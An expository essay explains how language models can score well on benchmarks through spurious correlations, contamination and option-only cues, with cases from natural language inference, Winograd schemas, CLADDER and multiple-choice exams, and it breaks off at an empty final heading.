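# How language models pass tests of a concept by statistical shortcuts

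## What a test of a concept is meant to show, and how a shortcut defeats it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In training, it predicts the hidden parts of passages, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Large models have billions or trillions of these numbers. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the result as a complex statistical model of how the words and phrases in the training text correlate. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind, which their makers have trained further to follow instructions.

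Because language models will answer questions on almost anything, researchers compare them by testing them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (Ananya) describes a popular benchmark, MMLU, which has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including anatomy and law. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The score matters mainly as evidence of how well a model reasons, since few people care about those particular word problems.

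### Why a few questions are enough for people

A concept is a rule that sorts cases into those that fall under it and those that do not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the concept "haiku", which sorts poems, with the fact "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809", which sorts nothing. Someone who has the concept can define a haiku, recognise one, write one on a given subject and complete one with a line missing. Many cognitive scientists require more. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human concepts as mental models that contain causal knowledge and let a person explain, predict and reason about how things might have gone otherwise. Sorting cases correctly is a weaker requirement, but it is enough to state the problem.

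A teacher cannot check a pupil's verdict on every poem, so the teacher asks for a definition of "haiku" and an example or two. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this works because people misunderstand the concept in only a few, structured ways, out of endless possible ones. For example, a person who believes that the syllables run 5-8-5 instead of 5-7-5 will make the same mistake in every haiku. An examiner who knows the usual errors can therefore choose a few questions that catch all of them, and a pupil who answers every question correctly has none of the usual misunderstandings. A minimal set of such questions is called a "keystone".

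The argument depends on an assumption about how people make errors, so it doesn't hold for a system whose errors follow other patterns. Melanie Mitchell makes the same point about IQ tests and medical licensing exams in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a December 2025 lecture. She argues that such tests may work well on humans and still rest on assumptions that fail for a machine that can memorise vast amounts.

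Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A "construct" is an ability that can't be measured directly, the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to Cronbach and Meehl (1955) and describes its original core as two requirements, that tests of the same ability should give similar results and that tests of different abilities should give different ones.

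A related distinction is between performance, the observed score, and competence, the general ability behind it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate it with one student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from nerves. Language models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf report work by Hu and Frank in which models often did worse when asked outright whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English than when the researchers checked which sentence the models gave a higher probability. Scores can therefore mislead in either direction, and shortcuts are a reason to distrust high ones.

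### Three ways of lacking a concept

Suppose a test-taker must say whether each of several poems is a haiku. Someone without the concept of a haiku might answer in any of three ways.

Someone who believes that a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern has a misconception, a stable wrong belief that produces the same error on question after question. A student with a misconception loses marks on a decent test, and the pattern of errors shows a teacher what to correct.

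Another candidate has memorised the answer sheet, which earns full marks on the poems it covers but doesn't help with any others. Millière and Rathkopf give the extreme example of a giant lookup table of sums, which would not be competent at addition because it could not answer a new sum. Language models usually memorise answers because of contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Ananya reports that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known benchmarks. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination, because most developers do not publish their training data.

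The remaining candidate has noticed a pattern in the test's punctuation. Suppose that whoever compiled the test copied the true haiku from a book that prints them without a closing full stop, and took the other poems from elsewhere. A missing full stop then goes with the answer "yes". This is a spurious correlation, a statistical link in a dataset between the right answer and a feature that plays no part in making it right. A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on such a link and fails when the link is removed. Unlike a memorised answer, a shortcut works on questions the candidate has never seen, and unlike a misconception, it may lose the candidate almost no marks.

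Shortcuts overlap with heuristics, which are simple rules that give the right answer in many cases but not all. "English plurals end in s" is a useful heuristic because it reflects how English usually works. On a test that happened to leave out words like "children" and "bus", the same rule would be a shortcut, because it would earn a perfect score only as a result of which words were on the list.

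Real spurious correlations are often harder to spot than a missing full stop. In one example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" must be either removed or repaired. The test-taker has to say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. Writers mention repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so word association alone can favour the right answer. Ananya recounts that Elazar and colleagues altered the challenge's sentences until they made no sense. RoBERTa, a language model of the time, still gave the expected answer in at least 60% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

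### A test with one telling word

A hypothetical yes/no test has 1,000 questions. In 900 of them, the word "never" appears if the answer is "no" and is absent if the answer is "yes". In the other 100, the reverse is true. A system that checks only for this word, answering "no" when it is present and "yes" when it is absent, scores 90%.

On another 1,000 questions from the same source, with the same writers and habits of phrasing, the system again scores 90%, give or take a point or so from random sampling. Its score on any set of questions is the share in which the word points to the right answer, so it scores zero if someone writes questions in which the word always points to the wrong one. The table compares the system with a person who has the concept but carelessly gets one question in ten wrong.

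| Questions | Looks only for the word | Has the concept, slips on one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| The original test | 90% | 90% |
| A fresh sample from the same source | about 90% | about 90% |
| Items on which the word agrees half the time | 50% | about 90% |
| Items on which the word always points the wrong way | 0% | about 90% |

The upper two rows describe how machine learning researchers have usually checked their results. They set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest, and test on the part held out. This detects plain memorisation well, because the held-out questions are new, but it doesn't detect a shortcut, because those questions contain the same spurious correlation as the training questions. Testing on a larger sample only measures the 90% more precisely. In the terms Mancoridis and colleagues use, a model that scores 95% on one random sample of exam questions can be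 expected to score about 95% on the next sample from the same pool of questions, but any broader conclusion needs a further assumption.

Someone could find the shortcut in the original data only if they already suspected the word "never" and scored the items where it predicts the right answer separately from those where it misleads. A test-taker who relies only on the word gets all 900 of the first group right and none of the 100 in the second, while the careless person gets about 810 and 90. This check doesn't work when the correlation is perfect, because there are no items on which the word misleads.

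A real system may also mix methods. If it works out half the questions properly and relies on the word for the rest, it scores 95% on the original test, five points more than the careless person, and 50% on the items built to mislead.

### Where the worry came from

The standard warning about shortcuts is the case of Hans, a Berlin horse famous in 1904 for doing arithmetic, spelling and reading the calendar by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who knew the answer and with questioners who did not. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that when Hans had to read a number off a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if not. He got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioner knew the answer and 3 of 31 when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, he answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner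 and 6% when he could not.

The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then deliberately gave the cue at the wrong number. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. As long as Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer, he would have kept answering new sums correctly, and it would have looked as if he could add.

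*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures in machine learning under the name "shortcut learning". In its smallest demonstration, a neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could pass a test on similar pictures by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer helped. In a more serious case, a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ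 between hospitals.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore proposed a maxim, adapted from an old rule of animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning explains the result well enough. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers apply such caution one-sidedly, doubting a model's successes but taking its failures at face value.

Mitchell and Krakauer raised the same worry about language models. Their main example is BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by present standards. It came close to human scores on a test of whether a statement fits an argument. Other researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right statement. When they altered the dataset so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly what guessing would achieve. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained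 only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

The models in these works have long been superseded, but one question that Mitchell and Krakauer raised is still open. If a system exploits correlations on such a large scale that its abilities match human understanding in practice, does it still make sense to call the correlations spurious? Millière and Rathkopf propose judging a method by how generally it works rather than by its resemblance to the human one, so a network that correctly adds any two numbers can add, even if its procedure is unlike a person's.

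In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined current models' solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. They judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model, came from numerical search, enumeration or guessing instead of the required derivation. These methods don't rely on a telltale word in the question, and some are not shortcuts in the strict sense. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, searched for primes nearby and multiplied until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it skips the intended number theory, but a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer correct. A model that spots a pattern in three cases and asserts it for all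 has much weaker grounds for its answer.

### Ways of looking for a shortcut

More questions of the same kind will not expose a shortcut, so researchers have to change something, which they do in six main ways.

- They remove the part of the input that a proper answer depends on and see whether the score survives, as Haynes and colleagues did when they covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found, according to *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), that some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before.
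- They change one fact in a familiar question, for instance by giving the cupboards transparent doors in the well-known story of a boy whose chocolate somebody moves while he is away.
- They ask for another use of the same concept, such as a verse in a rhyme scheme that the model has just defined.
- They ask the model to state the rule behind its answer and compare it with the rule that the designers had in mind.
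- They compare the model's wrong answers with people's, because a human misconception and a quirk of the dataset will usually lead to different mistakes.
- They look inside the model, to see what information its internal states carry and whether the answer depends on it.

Only the last of these looks inside the model. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain why it has two parts. A researcher may be able to read from the model's internal activity where the boy in the story believes his chocolate is, but the model may not use that information. The stronger test is to alter the internal state and see whether the answer changes. Van Duijn and colleagues find that such work is scarce and mostly confined to small models and narrow tasks because it requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training.

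## Sentence-understanding tests answered from part of the sentence

Natural language inference is a reading task with two sentences, so a researcher can test whether it requires both by removing one. The test-taker assumes that the first sentence, the premise, is true and decides whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may be running for some other reason.

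*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 2017 claim that a system must handle "nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding" to do natural language inference well. The paper proposes a much weaker condition, that the answer should at least depend on both sentences.

### Clues in the way people wrote the questions

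The best-known dataset, SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), has about 550,000 sentence pairs. To get so many, its makers paid online workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for every photo caption they were shown. A successor, MultiNLI (MNLI), used the same method with premises from fiction, letters and telephone speech.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues, also using only the hypotheses, got 69.0% on SNLI with a small neural network. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating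 Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found the same effect in a compact model, ELECTRA-Small. It scored 89.4% on SNLI when trained with the premises and 61.6% when trained without them, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The clues come from the workers' habits. The quickest way to contradict a caption is to negate it or say that everyone in it is asleep. Román Jaimes counted the phrase "nobody is" 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, every time in a contradiction. Hypotheses containing "is sleeping" are contradictions 86% of the time. For "a cat" the figure is 85%, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. For entailments, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and for neutral hypotheses they added a purpose or an adjective. The example about the two dogs comes from the workers'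 instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers picked up some of these habits from it. Length is also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

Not every inference dataset has the problem. Poliak and colleagues tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and it did better than always guessing the most common label on six. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result from systems that saw both sentences was 80.6%. They also concede that answering without the premise is sometimes legitimate. One science dataset contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a model could label correctly by knowing biology, as an educated reader would, rather than by using a shortcut such as associating "nobody" with the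 label "contradiction".

These experiments show that a system could pass much of the test without reading the premise. It is harder to tell whether systems that did read it relied on the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into the items their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. But a model that followed the classifier's clues exactly would have scored zero on the second group, so these models were evidently doing part of the task properly, with a good deal of help from the clues.

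Román Jaimes used a stricter check that keeps the hypothesis fixed and edits the premise until the right label changes. For example, moving two boys and their trampoline indoors turns "The boys are outside" from an entailment into a contradiction. Because the hypothesis is the same in both versions, a model that uses only the hypothesis can't get both right. ELECTRA-Small got both right in 63.5% of pairs, and further training that included such pairs raised this to 81.0%. For comparison, a model with 89.4% accuracy and independent errors would get both right in about 80% of pairs.

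### Three rules that ignore most of the grammar

A model can use both sentences but only check whether the words of one appear in the other. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out whether models did this. It targets three rules, each a narrower version of the one before. For each rule, the table gives an example where it fails and the scores of BERT, the strongest of the four models they tested.

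| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Example where the rule is wrong | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
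| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues had reason to suspect these rules in particular. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by adding a crude rule about negation, without giving up the overlap rule.

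HANS has 30,000 items, generated from sentence templates, and each rule gives the right answer on half of the items that test it. The vocabulary was chosen so that anyone in a sentence could plausibly have done anything it describes, which keeps models from using plausibility to pick an answer. The only possible answers are that the hypothesis follows or that it doesn't, so guessing scores 50%. After training on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test but 4% to 16% on the HANS items where the rules give the wrong answer. The three older models never scored above 11% on those items. Scores this far below 50% are stronger evidence of a shortcut than scores near 50%, because guessing would get about half the items right, and a model would get nearly all of them wrong only by applying something like the wrong rule.

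BERT did not always apply the rules. It scored 0% when subject and object changed places ("The senators mentioned the artist", so "The artist mentioned the senators"), but 39% on sentences with two nouns joined by "and". It also had relevant grammatical information. Earlier work had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS. They attributed its earlier failures mainly to MNLI, which had provided too little training signal for BERT to use its grammatical information. When they left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT handled certain of them well but scored 0% on passive sentences that did entail the hypothesis.

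People make mistakes on HANS too. Online participants averaged 76%, well below the 92% that others had measured for the same kind of participant on MNLI, while three linguists averaged 97%. The online participants did about equally well where the answer was "entailment" (75%) and where it wasn't (77%), so they can't have been answering "entailment" whenever the words matched. People can make a similar mistake with single sentences, though. In an earlier experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin.

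It is less clear how much of BERT's failure on HANS comes from the shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that the misleading HANS items also contain constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences opening with "probably". They tested RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on ordinary MNLI items in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. It scored 93.6% on these and 56.2% on the corresponding HANS items. Part of the failure on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar. The MNLI items are also an imperfect test, since many exceptions to the overlap rule in that dataset contain a negation that hints at the answer. The true size of the effect probably lies between the two results.

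### Testing a word for a link to the answer

Looking for suspicious words by eye finds "nobody" easily enough and misses subtler cases. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues propose a statistical test. They start from the idea that in a real test of language understanding, no single word should say anything about the answer, because context can always reverse it. If that holds in a dataset with three equally common labels, a third of the items containing any given word should carry each label. The test measures how far the observed share departs from the expected one, in units of the variation that chance would produce:

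z = (observed share − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the expected share and n is the number of times the word occurs. Suppose a word appears in 400 items and 65% of them are contradictions. The observed share exceeds the expected one third by 0.317. Chance variation is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 400), or about 0.0236, so z is about 13.4. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and with so many tests a few large z values will occur by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a strict threshold, corresponding to a z of roughly 5, which the word in this example far exceeds.

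A large z is strong evidence that a link exists, but the link itself may be weak. In Román Jaimes's counts, the phrase "man is" occurs 56,721 times in SNLI and goes with contradiction 36% of the time. Its z is also about 13, yet guessing "contradiction" whenever "man is" appears would do barely better than chance. Gardner and colleagues still consider such weak links important, because there are many of them and models learn them. They gave single words, with no other context, to a model trained on SNLI. Its probability for "contradiction" was on average 12.5 points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. They admit that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

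They also explain why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a test has two labels, "yes" and "no", and a certain word would naturally occur equally often with each. Each time writers draft a "no" item containing the word, they discard it with probability r and start again. For every "yes" item with the word, only 1 − r "no" items survive, so the share of "yes" is 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, the share is two thirds. A larger dataset from the same writers only brings the observed share closer to two thirds, and makes the bias easier to detect, both for a statistical test and for a model.

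The objection to this approach is that it also flags legitimate links between words and labels. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise, so the z-test would flag both. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the verdict unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might well dislike pizza, but they would be very unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Eisenstein also shows with a small artificial grammar that words are uncorrelated with the label only under a perfect balance that real text will almost never have, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are dangerous.

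Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an item's label changes when the word is replaced, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an item with a different label changes that item's label to the first one. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a good reader ignores it. But even a perfect reader needs to know whether the gap in "The differential will ... grow" contains a "not" to tell whether the sentence contradicts its premise, so using that word is an error only when the reader relies on it alone.

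I find this convincing as a limit on the z-test, but it does little to rescue SNLI.

A perfect reader combines "not" with the premise, but the classifiers that scored 61% to 69% had no premise. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. Removing such correlations from a dataset is harder than finding them. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place and too much throws away meaningful information.

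A pattern's link to a label in the data also doesn't prove that a particular model uses the pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns in MNLI, kept those reliably linked to a label, and then edited each pattern out of sample items without changing the right answer. If the trained model's prediction changed, it had been using the pattern. BERT depended on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. Removing the contradiction clues that BERT used didn't affect RoBERTa's predictions.

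### Winograd schemas and their twins

The Winograd Schema Challenge was designed to guard against word association. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or so, and the difference reverses the answer. In the example of the tree and the roof, the differing words are "removed" and "repaired". A system that chooses "roof" because of words that appear in both questions will get one right and the other wrong, scoring 50%.

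The defence is incomplete because the changed word may itself favour one candidate, as "repaired" favours "roof". Such leftover clues could explain why RoBERTa scored at least 60% on the meaningless sentences that Elazar and colleagues made for *Back to Square One* (2021). In 2018, Poliak and colleagues had found no such clues in a related set of pronoun questions, where their premise-blind model scored 49.95%. The datasets differ, but a partial-input test can rule out only the clues that its model can detect, and RoBERTa had learned from far more text than the 2018 model.

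*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that scores on the original challenge rose from 57.1% in 2018, for the first system to beat chance, to 90.1% a year later, for a version of RoBERTa with extra training. If the 60% on meaningless sentences is comparable, association explains some of the 90.1% but leaves about 30 points unexplained.

WinoGrande, a much larger set of about 44,000 crowdsourced questions, was meant to be harder to answer by shortcuts. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes its filter, AFLite. RoBERTa first converts each question into a list of numbers, and many simple classifiers train on random portions of the data. The filter then discards questions that more than 75% of the classifiers answer correctly, on the theory that these questions must contain a clue. Repeating this process left 12,282 questions.

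The filter removed clues, but it also broke up many of the twin pairs that were the original protection against them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that slightly more than half of the remaining questions had lost their twins. Many of the remaining questions also do not meet the definition of a Winograd schema. One system reached 91.2% on WinoGrande, which the same paper attributes to something other than progress in common sense. People score 94%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), and GPT-4 scored 87.5% with a few examples in its prompt.

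### A newer benchmark made by a program

Apart from GPT-4, nearly all of these systems had trained on thousands of questions from the test's own dataset, which makes its quirks easy to learn. A chatbot that answers from an instruction alone hasn't been trained this way, so BERT's scores on HANS are a poor guide to how well the chatbot would do. In newer benchmarks, a program often writes the questions instead of crowd workers. It can produce as many as anyone wants, so a model can't have memorised them in advance.

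Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, examined CLADDER, a program released in 2023 that generates causal reasoning questions. It chooses a diagram of what causes what, fills in probabilities, and turns the result into a short story with a yes/no question, such as whether doing one thing will make another more likely. Earlier researchers had rated CLADDER among the benchmarks least prone to shortcuts.

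The test has many such shortcuts. On one common type of question, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, even when the story contains as many as seven probabilities. On another type, the phrasing of the question determines the answer, regardless of the number shown. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers and the presence of certain words. It scored 87%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, allowed to reason before answering, scored 94.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5%.

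They then removed the background conditions and the causal diagram from the questions. A formal solution needs both, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed probabilities, so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 always got one question right, but almost always got it wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

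Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models were trained on CLADDER questions and learned the program's patterns. They show that this could happen using four open models that had probably not been trained on CLADDER. These models scored between 52% and 64% at first, and all of them scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples. But Clarke and colleagues can't inspect the commercial models' training data, so they can only infer that it included CLADDER questions.

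Their own breakdown by question type only partly fits that explanation. On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%, so GPT-5.5 wasn't using the random forest's clues there. On the questions whose phrasing gives the answer away, the random forest scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning only 69.7%, although a model that had learned the program's habits should have done best on these. The 50% benchmark for the incomplete questions is also a little too low, because in some of CLADDER's diagrams one thing has no effect on the other, and a sound reasoner could see that without any numbers.

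The last experiment used CounterBench, a causal-reasoning benchmark published in 2026. The random forest scored 79.1% on it despite being trained only on CLADDER, so the newer benchmark contains some of the same clues. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which means that they weren't exploiting those clues either. Clarke and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that success on CLADDER doesn't carry over. They may be right, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning did no better than GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations older, and the prompt called for a one-word answer, so the scores could also reflect a problem with the set-up.

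They recommend comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public data. Poliak and colleagues similarly wanted every inference dataset to come with the score of a model that can't see the premise. On CLADDER, GPT-5.5 scores about eight points higher than the simple model, a random forest, and almost 45 points higher than guessing.

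## Multiple-choice exams answered from the options

In natural language inference, every question has the same three possible answers. The options in a multiple-choice exam are written separately for each question and can contain clues to the correct answer. Test-writers call the question the stem and the wrong options distractors. Frederick J. Kelly introduced the format in 1916 as a quick alternative to marking essays. He later warned that such tests reduce learning to finding shortcuts, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*.

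### Why picking is easier than producing

A pupil asked to name the capital of Australia must recall "Canberra", but one choosing between Canberra, Vienna, Lima and Oslo only needs to know that the other three are not in Australia. Chandak and colleagues describe the difference formally. An open question has a set of correct answers, often with many wordings, and the test-taker must produce one of them. A multiple-choice question supplies a correct answer and several incorrect ones, and the test-taker only has to tell the correct one from the rest. The test-taker can do this using any difference between them, even one unrelated to the question.

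Writers create such differences without meaning to. Someone who wants the right option to be beyond dispute may add qualifications, which make it longer and more specific than the rest. If the distractors all come from one category, the right answer may be the odd one out. If the writer makes the distractors by altering the right answer, they will all resemble it more than they resemble each other. The following invented question has its stem hidden:

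- A. A blue flag with a white cross
- B. A red flag with a white star
- C. A red flag with a white cross
- D. A red flag with a yellow cross

Three of the flags are red, three have a white figure on them, and three have a cross. Only C has all three features, and each of the others differs from C in exactly one, as if the writer had started from C and changed one detail at a time. C is the right answer to the question, which was "What does the flag of Denmark look like?" Choosing the option with the most common features would fail if the distractors were the flags of Sweden, Finland and England, because each option would be the right answer to some question and the most common background would be white.

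A reader who knows flags could also have recognised C as Denmark's and guessed the question. Unlike counting features, this requires some knowledge of flags.

### Models that see only the options

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, hid the question stems of three benchmarks from four open models. Each prompt contained between 5 and 25 solved examples, followed by four options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The highest score was 58.5%, by Meta's LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of how a described scene continues. Only in HellaSwag did people write the right answers and a language model write the wrong ones, so the models may have recognized the right answers by their style.

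Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Qwen3-4B trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Several of these benchmarks were meant to improve on earlier ones. The second version of TruthfulQA came out after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the first. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that was supposed to have fewer such problems. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional distractors, and the trained model beat guessing by 31 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 14 on MMLU. *BenchMarker* (Balepur,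 Rajasekaran et al., 2026) audited 12 benchmarks and also found that repairs dealt with the flaw they targeted but introduced others, such as implausible distractors or more than one correct answer.

The scores in the table show how much information the options contain, which is more than an ordinary model extracts from them. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro with the special training and 23% without it. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model does not necessarily use these clues when it has the whole question. The same caveat applies to inference tests without the premise.

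### Guessing the hidden question

A model that succeeds without the stem may be remembering the test, reacting to a crude cue or working out what the question must have been. Balepur and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations. To test for memory, they restored the stem but made the options useless, for instance by printing the right answer four times, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline in only one case, and barely, so they probably weren't relying on remembered letters. However, a model that remembered the wording of the right answer instead of its letter would also fail this test, even though it could recognise that answer among real distractors.

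They then showed the models each option on its own and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted two options, one of them right, earned half a mark, as if it had guessed between the two. On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have gained something from comparing the options.

Finally, each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing directly from the options. In a hand-checked sample, LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and then chose the right option in 43 cases. In those cases, 42% of its questions meant the same as the hidden one, compared with none when it chose a wrong option.

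Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models that could write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without seeing the question stems. Reasoning significantly improved scores in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the stem was present, but in only 15 when it was missing.

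The researchers read 180 of the written traces. In some, the model relied on crude cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. These cues were more common in traces that led to incorrect answers. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, rejected options that were false in themselves ("rabbits eat plants, not mice") or inferred a question. On ARC, the inferred question matched the original in 83% of cases when the model answered correctly, against 9% when it answered incorrectly. The model could also have recalled a matching question from memory. A trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, although these traces did mention clues that the researchers had planted.

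Replacing an option can show whether a model used a crude cue or knowledge, without relying on its reasoning trace. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question. The question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The model correctly chose the engine, reasoning that everything else belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer, the model picked the glass bottle.

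People use such tricks too. Students with partial knowledge eliminate options they know are wrong and guess among the rest, so guides for test-writers advise keeping the options similar in content. But people may gain much less from the tricks than models do. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) wrote a medical exam about an organ that doesn't exist, so nobody could know the answers. Models averaged 64%, while physicians scored 27%, about what guessing among four options would give. If ordinary medical exams contain similar clues, a model and a doctor with the same score may have quite different amounts of medical knowledge.

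### Grading answers in the model's own words

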